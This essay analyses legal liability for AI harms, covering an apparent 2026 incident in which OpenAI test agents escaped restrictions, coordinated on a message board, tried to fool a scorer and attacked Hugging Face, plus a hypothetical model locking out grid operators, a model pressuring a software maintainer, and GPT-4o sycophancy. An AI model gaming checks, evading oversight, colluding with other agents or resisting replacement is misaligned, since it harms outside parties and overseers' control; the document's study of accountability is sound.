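The war was a but-for cause of the shootdowns, since nobody would have fired without an invasion, but it was a background condition, like oxygen in a house fire. A more useful comparison is the same war with a Patriot system that the Army had already fixed. The faults could appear without a war. Tests had revealed similar problems before 2003, and Hawley reported in 2017 that they still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script. The war also can't explain why the Army had done so little in the eleven years since Hawley's warning.

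The war explains why these faults killed people when they did. It put thousands of friendly flights in front of about 60 batteries, one of them without its usual communications. It also made hesitation dangerous, because a crew that waited to fire on a real anti-radiation missile could be killed within about a minute.

This danger was a good reason to use Patriot. Its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. If the Army had switched Patriot off, one missile could easily have killed more than three people. But the need for Patriot doesn't excuse the condition it was in, because loading the missing codes, or limiting the rules to the anti-radiation missiles Iraq was thought to have, would not have weakened the defense against ballistic missiles.

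After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. No Patriot fired again during the invasion. Commanders could evidently impose restraint in the middle of a war, but they were also lucky that no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley says that asking permission would often have taken too long to stop one.

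Unlike a misaligned AI, Patriot had no aims of its own. It compared radar tracks with rules and sometimes misidentified them. It had no reason to behave better in exercises than in battle, so the exercises gave the Army accurate warning of its faults. When commanders withdrew permission to fire, the firing stopped. The model in the grid case, by contrast, locked out its operators when they tried to replace it. Keeping launchers on standby would be a much weaker safeguard against a system like that if it could find a way to make them ready.

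### If the supplier had warned the army

War also changes whom victims can sue. Federal law generally lets people sue the US government for negligence, but not over combat in wartime, and courts don't allow service members to sue it for injuries suffered in the course of service. That leaves the weapon's manufacturer, which may have its own defense.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash into the sea in 1983 but couldn't get out and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded him $725,000. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a supplier isn't liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

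1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

The Court reasoned that choosing a military design often means trading safety against effectiveness in combat, and that this choice belongs to the government. If juries could hold suppliers liable for the government's choice, suppliers would raise their prices and the government would pay. The Court added the third condition because a supplier might otherwise keep quiet about a danger to protect its contract.

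Justice Brennan objected in dissent that approval might be only a "rubber stamp", and that the defense would protect a supplier that had missed an obvious defect. The second objection is especially relevant to AI because the supplier has to disclose only the dangers it knows about. A developer that tests its model less therefore has less to disclose.

Suppose a company supplies an army with an AI system that identifies targets for air defense. The company's safety team finds that the system sometimes reports a target as confirmed when it hasn't checked, and the company warns the army in writing. The army expects an attack within days and uses the system anyway. The system reports a friendly aircraft as a confirmed enemy, and the army shoots it down.

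The warning meets the third condition if it told the army everything important that the company knew. The other two conditions are harder to meet. An army would probably specify how fast and accurate the system must be, but it couldn't specify a trained model's goals as precisely as an engineer can draw a hatch. In the Court's example, the government specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its construction, and the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. A manufacturer can also be liable for a stock helicopter that the government orders by model number, and a commercial AI model bought off the shelf closely resembles that case.

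If the contract did require truthful reports, the system did not conform to it, so the second condition fails instead. Even a supplier that gave an honest warning will therefore have trouble using this defense if its system's misalignment caused the harm, because either the government never approved the harmful feature or the feature violated the specifications. The defense works better for something the army deliberately ordered, such as an automatic mode that fires unless an operator stops it.

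The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) points the same way. A soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan sued the contractor responsible for supervising the bomber, who worked there. The lower courts rejected the suit because it arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the specific conduct at issue. Justice Alito argued in dissent that such trials would have juries judging military decisions in a war zone. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could still give contractors broader protection.

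A supplier that can't use the defense isn't automatically liable, because the victims would still have to prove their case under state law. The supplier could argue that the army made an informed decision to go ahead, but the warning would also prove that the supplier knew about the danger when it delivered the system.

The warning also affects who is at fault. The army could no longer claim it didn't know about the risk, so it would have to show that the attack it feared was worse than the risk it took. The supplier would be less at fault than one that kept quiet, but it would still share the blame, because it could have refused to deliver the system or restricted its use by contract. Its share would be larger if it expected the army to ignore the warning.

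The AI company Anthropic kept restrictions of this kind in 2026, refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon excluded Claude from its systems as a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in September. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably do so.

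## The Hugging Face attack: does an AI's own choice end its developer's responsibility?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction) could hack. Several hundred of them escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and some remarked beforehand that they probably had no permission. The Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft because their software misread radar tracks, but this attack is harder to describe as a malfunction. When a person knowingly commits a crime, courts often treat that choice as ending the responsibility of whoever made the crime possible. OpenAI's responsibility may therefore depend partly on whether an AI can make such a choice.

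### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program and bring back a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

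OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated anyway on an improvised message board. The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

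Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its code, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

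Some of the agents' written reasoning reads like a person setting aside a moral doubt. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then mentioned its goal. Another decided against doing real harm, then continued after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But at the height of the attack, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board quickly joined in.

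Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log. The intruders reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or datasets, according to a company statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). OpenAI was testing the models, not deploying them, and had left off the safeguards it applies to its public products to measure everything the models could do. A careful developer should test a model before release, whereas the executives in the grid case cut their testing short. But the test put Hugging Face and its customers at risk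 without their knowledge, much as a deployment would have.

### What OpenAI had seen before the attack

OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
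| June 27 | A security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded an internal service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the known weaknesses |
| July 7 | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents found new ways to communicate and reach the internet | OpenAI had no monitor reading these agents' reasoning |
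| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 19–20 | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

By early July the agents were a suspect system, since OpenAI had evidence that they were breaking out of their restrictions. But the evidence was spread among several groups, and, as at Boeing, the people with the most authority seem to have known only part of it.

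OpenAI attributes the attack partly to misalignment. The agents cheated, kept going when a task looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Training probably made this worse. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training then reinforced it.

OpenAI also blames its own safeguards. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT made the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it "should never have occurred".

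If OpenAI's estimates are right, the missing monitors were a but-for cause of the attack, and so was the agents' misalignment. Restarting the tests on July 7 was also a but-for cause. But this kind of causation doesn't settle whether OpenAI is responsible.

### California's complaint

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew or should have known was weak, and missed or ignored signs that the models had already escaped. The complaint attributes this to a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. California still has to prove these allegations.

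News reports generally blamed the agents. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), for example, says they "went rogue". California's complaint calls the same event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", which treats the company as the attacker and the agents as its instruments.

But California's case still relies partly on the agents' independence. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the models deceive the systems meant to monitor them. These claims are consistent if OpenAI knew that its agents were hard to control, because a developer can foresee that an agent will act independently, just as an owner can foresee that a dog will slip its lead.

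The figure of 80 incidents supports the claim that OpenAI misled people, since OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. The figure is weaker evidence of foresight, because an incident that OpenAI discovered in August, while searching its old records, can't show what it expected in early July. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 are better evidence of foresight, because people at OpenAI investigated them at the time.

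OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to "single out" the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Calling the challenge industry-wide may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it weakens any claim that the attack was unforeseeable, because if every major lab knew that agents might behave this way, OpenAI did too.

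The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered the problem. California says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's published account is that its own alert on July 19 led it to the agents, and that it then contacted Hugging Face, which had disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker three days earlier.

The claim about culture will probably be the hardest to prove. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, which looks hasty, but the people responsible may have thought they had fixed the problem. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, despite what it called significant cost and delay. So it could stop when it understood the danger, although by then the whole industry was watching. None of this shows that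 a rival caused the haste in July, and the complaint's introduction blames OpenAI's priorities, not its competitors.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organizations it has sued. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each organization, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misled customer separately, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

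The case is at an early stage, and no trial has tested either account. California is suing under its law against unfair business practices and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that the whole community shares. OpenAI's public statements could violate the unfair business practices law regardless of who caused the attack. California is not suing for negligence, and the question of whether the agents' choice relieves OpenAI of responsibility would arise more directly if a victim did.

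### When someone else's choice ends liability

In law, an intervening cause is anything that happens after a defendant's careless act and helps bring about the harm. Most intervening causes make no difference to liability. If a driver knocks a pedestrian down and a second car then runs the pedestrian over, the first driver usually remains liable. A superseding cause is an intervening cause that ends the defendant's liability.

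Hart and Honoré thought that a free, deliberate and informed human act was the clearest example of an intervening cause. A railroad's liability in a 1910 Kentucky case, *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge*, depended on whether there had been such an act. The railroad's tank car derailed and spilled gasoline into a street. A man named Duerr struck a match, and the explosion injured Watson. Duerr said he was lighting a cigar, but there was evidence that he meant to start a fire. The court held that the railroad could be liable if Duerr had merely been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously, even though the physical events were the same either way.

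There is an exception when someone had a duty to guard against the other person's act. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left his customer's house unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in and took her jewelry. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the decorator still had to pay, because the reason for locking a door is to keep thieves out. A duty to guard against thieves would have little point if a theft excused the person who broke it.

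The Restatements of Torts, summaries of American law that courts often follow, include the same exception. Under section 449 of the second Restatement, a defendant who is negligent partly because someone might act in a certain way remains liable if that person does so, even if the act is a crime. Section 34 of the third Restatement is more general. When an independent act also contributes to the harm, the defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful.

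*Home Office v Dorset Yacht*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970, is closer to what happened at OpenAI. Three officers took seven young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour for a training exercise and went to bed, leaving them unsupervised. The boys, five of whom had escaped from custody before, took a yacht and damaged another. The Home Office argued that it couldn't be responsible for what the boys chose to do. The majority disagreed, because taking a boat was an obvious way to get off an island, and preventing that was part of the officers' job.

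Like the boys in *Dorset Yacht*, OpenAI's agents had a record of escaping, and OpenAI had left them without the supervision it used elsewhere. The case against OpenAI is stronger in one respect, because it had trained the agents and reinforced some of their cheating, whereas the officers hadn't formed the boys' characters. But the judges in *Dorset Yacht* wanted to limit liability, and Lord Diplock would have restricted it to harm suffered by people with property near the place of escape. Physical distance doesn't constrain an agent on the internet, so a court that wanted a similar limit could ask which companies the agents had a particular reason to attack. Hugging Face would rank high among them because it hosts material from AI tests.

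### Dogs, children and employees

Hart and Honoré's rule concerns human acts, and an AI isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it. If the AI's choice ended the developer's liability, the victims might have nobody to claim from, whereas the decorator's customer could in theory have sued the thief.

That is a reason for caution but not a decisive one, because the law sometimes leaves victims with no one to sue. A careless person may escape liability if lightning of a kind nobody could have expected causes the harm. A developer could argue that an extraordinary act by an AI should have the same effect. But unlike lightning, which the defendant did nothing to produce, an AI's behavior comes largely from how its developer trained it.

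An animal is a better comparison. A dog chooses whom to bite, in some sense, but its choice doesn't release the owner from responsibility. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner who knows that a normally harmless animal has an unusual tendency to do harm is liable for that harm even without negligence. A developer that suspects its system is misaligned is much like the owner of a dog that has already growled at visitors. However, courts haven't extended this rule to AI, and an AI system, unlike a dog, can be told what it may not do.

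Children can be told what to do, but the law expects less judgment from them than from adults. Someone who hands a dangerous thing to a child is usually responsible for what the child foreseeably does with it. Even in *Carter v. Towne*, the gunpowder case, the seller was excused for a reason other than the child's own choice. OpenAI's agents were far more skilled than any child, but Hart and Honoré didn't have skill in mind. An agent that drops its objection because another agent has posted "GO" doesn't seem to have an adult's independent judgment.

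Employers have to pay for many of the wrongs their employees commit, even though employees have an adult's judgment. An employer is liable if the employee was doing the job, even in a forbidden way, but usually not if the employee was pursuing private business. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, observed that OpenAI had told its models to hack but not to "leave the building". Most of the agents left to pass the test OpenAI had set, like a salesman who lies to close a sale. Others stopped working on their own tasks and served the group instead, which a lawyer could describe as private business.

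The comparison fails here because an employer is liable for a wrong that the employee committed, and in law an AI can't commit one. But an employer who isn't liable for what an employee does on private business may still be liable for poor supervision. The Home Office had to answer for the boys on roughly that basis, and poor supervision is also the natural basis for a claim against OpenAI.

### Was it deliberate?

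If a court treated agents as capable of breaking the chain of causation, it would have to decide whether they had acted freely and knew what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realized the attack was outside their task and unethical. A human hacker who wrote what the agents wrote would have trouble claiming ignorance.

Another incident from July 2026 makes this evidence look less conclusive. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would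 be harmful.

The model may have known it was doing harm and not cared, or it may hold the right opinion when asked but fail to apply it while pursuing a task. People do this too, though seldom so completely. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which at least treats it as more than a technical fault. OpenAI's agents are a clearer case because some of them raised the ethical problem while deciding what to do.

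Even so, a deliberate act isn't necessarily free in Hart and Honoré's sense, which excludes acts that someone else induced or pressured a person into. OpenAI gave the agents tasks that some of them couldn't complete, and its training rewarded persistence and, by accident, cheating. Developers can't easily call an AI's decision independent of them when their own training produced the tendency behind it. This argument applies to any trained model, so it may be a better reason for denying that an AI can be a superseding cause than its lack of legal personality, which a legislature could change.

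### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has restricted this defense since January 2026. Under Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't avoid civil liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the agents had decided to attack on their own.

Under the statute, a plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim before a developer is liable for what its system did, and the developer can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. OpenAI could argue that nobody could have expected hundreds of isolated agents to organize themselves. It could also point out that users had left Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet.

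Under AB 316, the developer's executives in the grid case couldn't defend themselves by saying that the model chose to lock out its operators. They could still argue that no one could have predicted a lockout from the safety team's findings, or that the power company shouldn't have relied on one new model. The law removes the simplest excuse and leaves the parties to argue about what the developer should have foreseen.

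### Does suspicion make the act foreseeable?

A developer that has reason to suspect its system is misaligned seems to have a weak argument that the system's own choice ends its liability. Using such a system without proper safeguards is negligent because the system might act against its instructions and hurt someone. If that happens, the act doesn't end the developer's liability under section 449, because the risk of such an act is what made the developer negligent. The more evidence of misalignment the developer had, the weaker its argument that the system's act broke the causal link between its decision and the harm.

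Whether harm counts as foreseeable, however, depends heavily on how one describes the risk. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open and surrounded it with paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns were foreseeable, even if an explosion wasn't. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a worker knocked a lid into a vat of extremely hot liquid. Anyone could have foreseen a splash, but the lid instead reacted with the liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal held that the employer wasn't liable. Both victims were burned by something obviously hot, but only the first employer was liable, so it is hard to predict how general a description of the risk a court will accept.

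The complaint against OpenAI raises the same difficulty. It says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Both can be true, because whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Probably nobody predicted that 700 agents would spend days attacking Hugging Face to learn about a scorer that didn't work as they thought. But people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over an internal service. Described in those general terms, the attack was the same kind of behavior, this time against an outside company.

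The grid case is less clear. The safety team had found that the model gave testers false accounts of its work, and the harm came from a lockout. A plaintiff would argue that both are ways of resisting human control. The developer would argue that lying about a test is very different from seizing a power grid, and a court might agree unless the team's report had connected the two. This gives executives a reason to prefer vague reports. Courts can reduce that incentive by asking what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, rather than what this developer wrote down.

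*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) proposes that courts decide some questions of foreseeability in advance, by category. American courts can consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the breach was the proximate cause of the harm. Abungu thinks the duty stage most urgently needs reform, because a judge who finds the harm unforeseeable there may end the case before anyone examines what the developer did. Under the proposal, courts would accept when deciding duty that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. They would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause, which would keep liability from becoming unlimited.

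This would help the families in the grid case more than Hugging Face, since the proposal covers only personal injury. The developer could also still argue about the lockout at the proximate cause stage. Another legal scholar, Gabriel Weil, would relax the proximate cause test too, according to Abungu. A developer could then be liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm.

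Abungu favors victims because developers choose to build systems nobody can fully understand or predict, since those systems perform better, and in Abungu's view they shouldn't then benefit from the unpredictability. This is persuasive where a developer had a more transparent alternative. But if no one knows how to build an equally capable model that people can understand, the developer could only choose an opaque model, a weaker one, or none at all, and a developer with a rival close behind will say that this was no real choice. OpenAI would find it hard to make that argument about the Hugging Face attack, because its agents wrote much of their reasoning in words that a monitor could read, and OpenAI hadn't turned the monitor on.

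Foreseeability alone doesn't make a developer negligent. This answers a critic who might also say that the argument from suspicion goes too far, because every developer knows that any model may misbehave and so every harm would be foreseeable. A company that discovers a worrying tendency, limits what the model can reach and watches it closely may have done everything that reasonable care requires. If so, it isn't liable in negligence when the model does harm anyway. Its suspicion only prevents it from claiming that the model's act was not its concern.

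The law is less settled on how likely the later act must be. In *Dorset Yacht*, Lord Reid thought that the earlier wrongdoer should remain liable only if the later human act was at least very likely. Executives who put the chance of a takeover at 2 percent could use this in their defense. The Restatement's approach suits such cases better, because a small chance of thousands of deaths can be what makes a decision negligent.

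### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers have argued that the problem is moral as well as legal. Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 that people can be responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. He argued that this is increasingly impossible with machines that learn, so nobody may be responsible for the results. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). Sparrow thought that blaming the programmers for such a weapon's decisions would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do after leaving home.

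Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use a weapon if nobody can be responsible for what it does. He did not mean to excuse anyone. A developer that relied on the same argument in court would be admitting that it had released something nobody could be responsible for.

The usual reply is that people can be responsible for using a machine they can't predict, just as someone who keeps a tiger in a garden is responsible when it escapes, even if they didn't know when it would. Parents also have no practical way to switch off a grown child, read its reasoning or keep it off the internet until they trust it, while developers can do some of this with a model, though less reliably as models become more capable. Ordinary people seem to agree with the reply, since participants in the bank-hacking experiments rated the developer highly as a cause even when the AI had chosen the crime.

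The reply works only where somebody was careless. If a developer runs every known test, monitors the model constantly and has no reason for suspicion, but the model hides its aims well enough to cause a disaster anyway, there may be nobody to blame. A legislature could still make the developer compensate the victims without finding it at fault, just as the owner of a dangerous animal has to pay for the harm it does.

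In OpenAI's case, by contrast, people made decisions at several points when they could have stopped the agents. But it may be hard to find one person who is clearly at fault. The team that saw the message board in May didn't run the tests in July. The staff who let the test continue on June 27 were responding to one alert, and the leaders who dealt with the compromise on July 5 apparently didn't know how the agents were cooperating. Each could say that someone else had the information they lacked. The company can't say that as easily, because they all worked for it. California has sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group without naming any individual.

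## GPT-4o: a launch date, a rival and the lawsuits that followed

California's complaint over the Hugging Face attack blames OpenAI's priorities but not its competitors, while families suing the company over ChatGPT blame both. The families say that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o in May 2024 to get ahead of Google, and that the model later encouraged their loved ones to end their lives. That launch is separate from an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users. The evidence that OpenAI rushed is much stronger for the launch than for the update.

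### One week of tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that testers had squeezed a set of safety evaluations into one week to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had chosen. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

These evaluations tested for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and employees expected the model to pass. A member of the team responsible told the *Post* a week was enough to finish them, but nobody wanted to work that way again. He also said OpenAI's leaders had agreed in April that if the results were alarming, the company would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process".

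According to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), the first of the families alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward to beat Google's release of Gemini, and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The *Post* didn't connect the date with Google or report that Altman had overruled anyone. The evidence for the squeezed week is good, but Google's part in it is still an allegation.

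Some of OpenAI's testing took much longer than a week. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside testers who worked from early March until late June, past the launch. They concentrated on the model's new voice features, and their topics included self-harm. During early testing, some people used language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model. OpenAI thought these cases seemed harmless but needed "continued investigation".

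### Training on approval

OpenAI has updated GPT-4o several times since its launch, and the update it released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. In its own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The review also explains how this probably happened. In training, the model writes replies to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using a mixture of signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

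An example with invented numbers shows how giving user approval more weight can favor flattery. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, but 60 percent of users would approve of the candid reply and 90 percent of the flattering one. If approval counts for 20 percent of the total score, the candid reply wins by 0.76 to 0.66. If approval counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Flattery wins whenever approval counts for more than 40 percent, and the weights can pass that point without anyone wanting flattery or noticing the change.

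Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and they liked it. But this trial measured much the same thing as the new training signal, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. The company had no test for flattery in its release process. Some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, a warning as imprecise as Boisjoly's about the cold on the night before the Challenger launch. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers over the testers' impressions, and wrote in its review that this "was the wrong call."

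Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI tested several versions of the update, and the one it chose stood out partly because people who tried it were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's review, however, says that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. How specific the warning was affects how much OpenAI is at fault, because overruling a specific warning is worse than overruling a vague unease.

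Neither account mentions a deadline or a rival's launch. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a rushed week in 2025 is a poor explanation for OpenAI's lack of one. Competition may have had a slower effect, by making return visits so important to OpenAI. In October 2025, after some users complained that a less flattering successor, GPT-5, was cold, the head of ChatGPT told employees in a message that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. This is direct evidence that competition influenced what OpenAI wanted from its chatbot, but it dates from six months after the update.

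### Misalignment, design choice or ordinary defect?

The April update seems to fit the definition of a misaligned system, because it used means that its developers didn't intend. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to "realign the model's behavior". The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* quotes an OpenAI developer who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". A system can be misaligned without plotting anything, so the update can fit the definition even though the model had no secret plan and, unlike the model in the grid case, didn't resist replacement. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's dishonesty similarly comes from its training.

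Plaintiffs have a reason to reject this description, since it is easier to blame a company for a model that behaved as the company wanted. Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. Tech Justice Law's complaint, *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, argues that the chatbot "performed exactly as OpenAI intended" because the company designed it to keep people talking. OpenAI did choose the April update partly because people came back to it. But that doesn't mean the company wanted the model to flatter them, and it began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

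The developer Willison (2025) called the episode "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's review to a good report on a system outage. Treating it as an ordinary bug fits the quick repair better than the cause, because engineers can usually find the faulty code behind a bug, while OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly.

The repair was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but Altman said the last couple of updates, which included that one, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. The flattery in the April update may therefore have been misalignment, while the flattery that remained was closer to a design choice, because OpenAI knew about it and accepted it to keep those improvements.

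### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the later suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. As Hendrix summarizes their complaint, they allege that GPT-4o made him dependent on it, urged him to hide his thoughts from his family, and helped and encouraged him to end his life. They say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the chatbot kept talking to him. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

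OpenAI replied in a November 2025 court filing that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The company also blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" in the filing, as quoted by LexisNexis. In its public statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it added that the family had quoted selectively from his chats and that OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal.

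The referrals are a serious point in OpenAI's favor, but they don't show that its safeguards worked. After the suit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The claim that nobody could have foreseen such use is weaker. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested an earlier model around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions about suicidal thoughts. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

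Many others have sued OpenAI since. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against the company (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and by December 1 there were 33 (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In April 2026 a federal judge let a separate suit over a murder-suicide go ahead alongside a state case about the same deaths (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The ruling was procedural and did not decide fault. In *Raine*, the court has not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether GPT-4o was defective or whether it caused the death, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

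A central dispute in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. If the families win this point, they may not have to prove that OpenAI hurried, or why. Otherwise, they will have to rely more on negligence, and the time OpenAI allowed for testing will matter much more.

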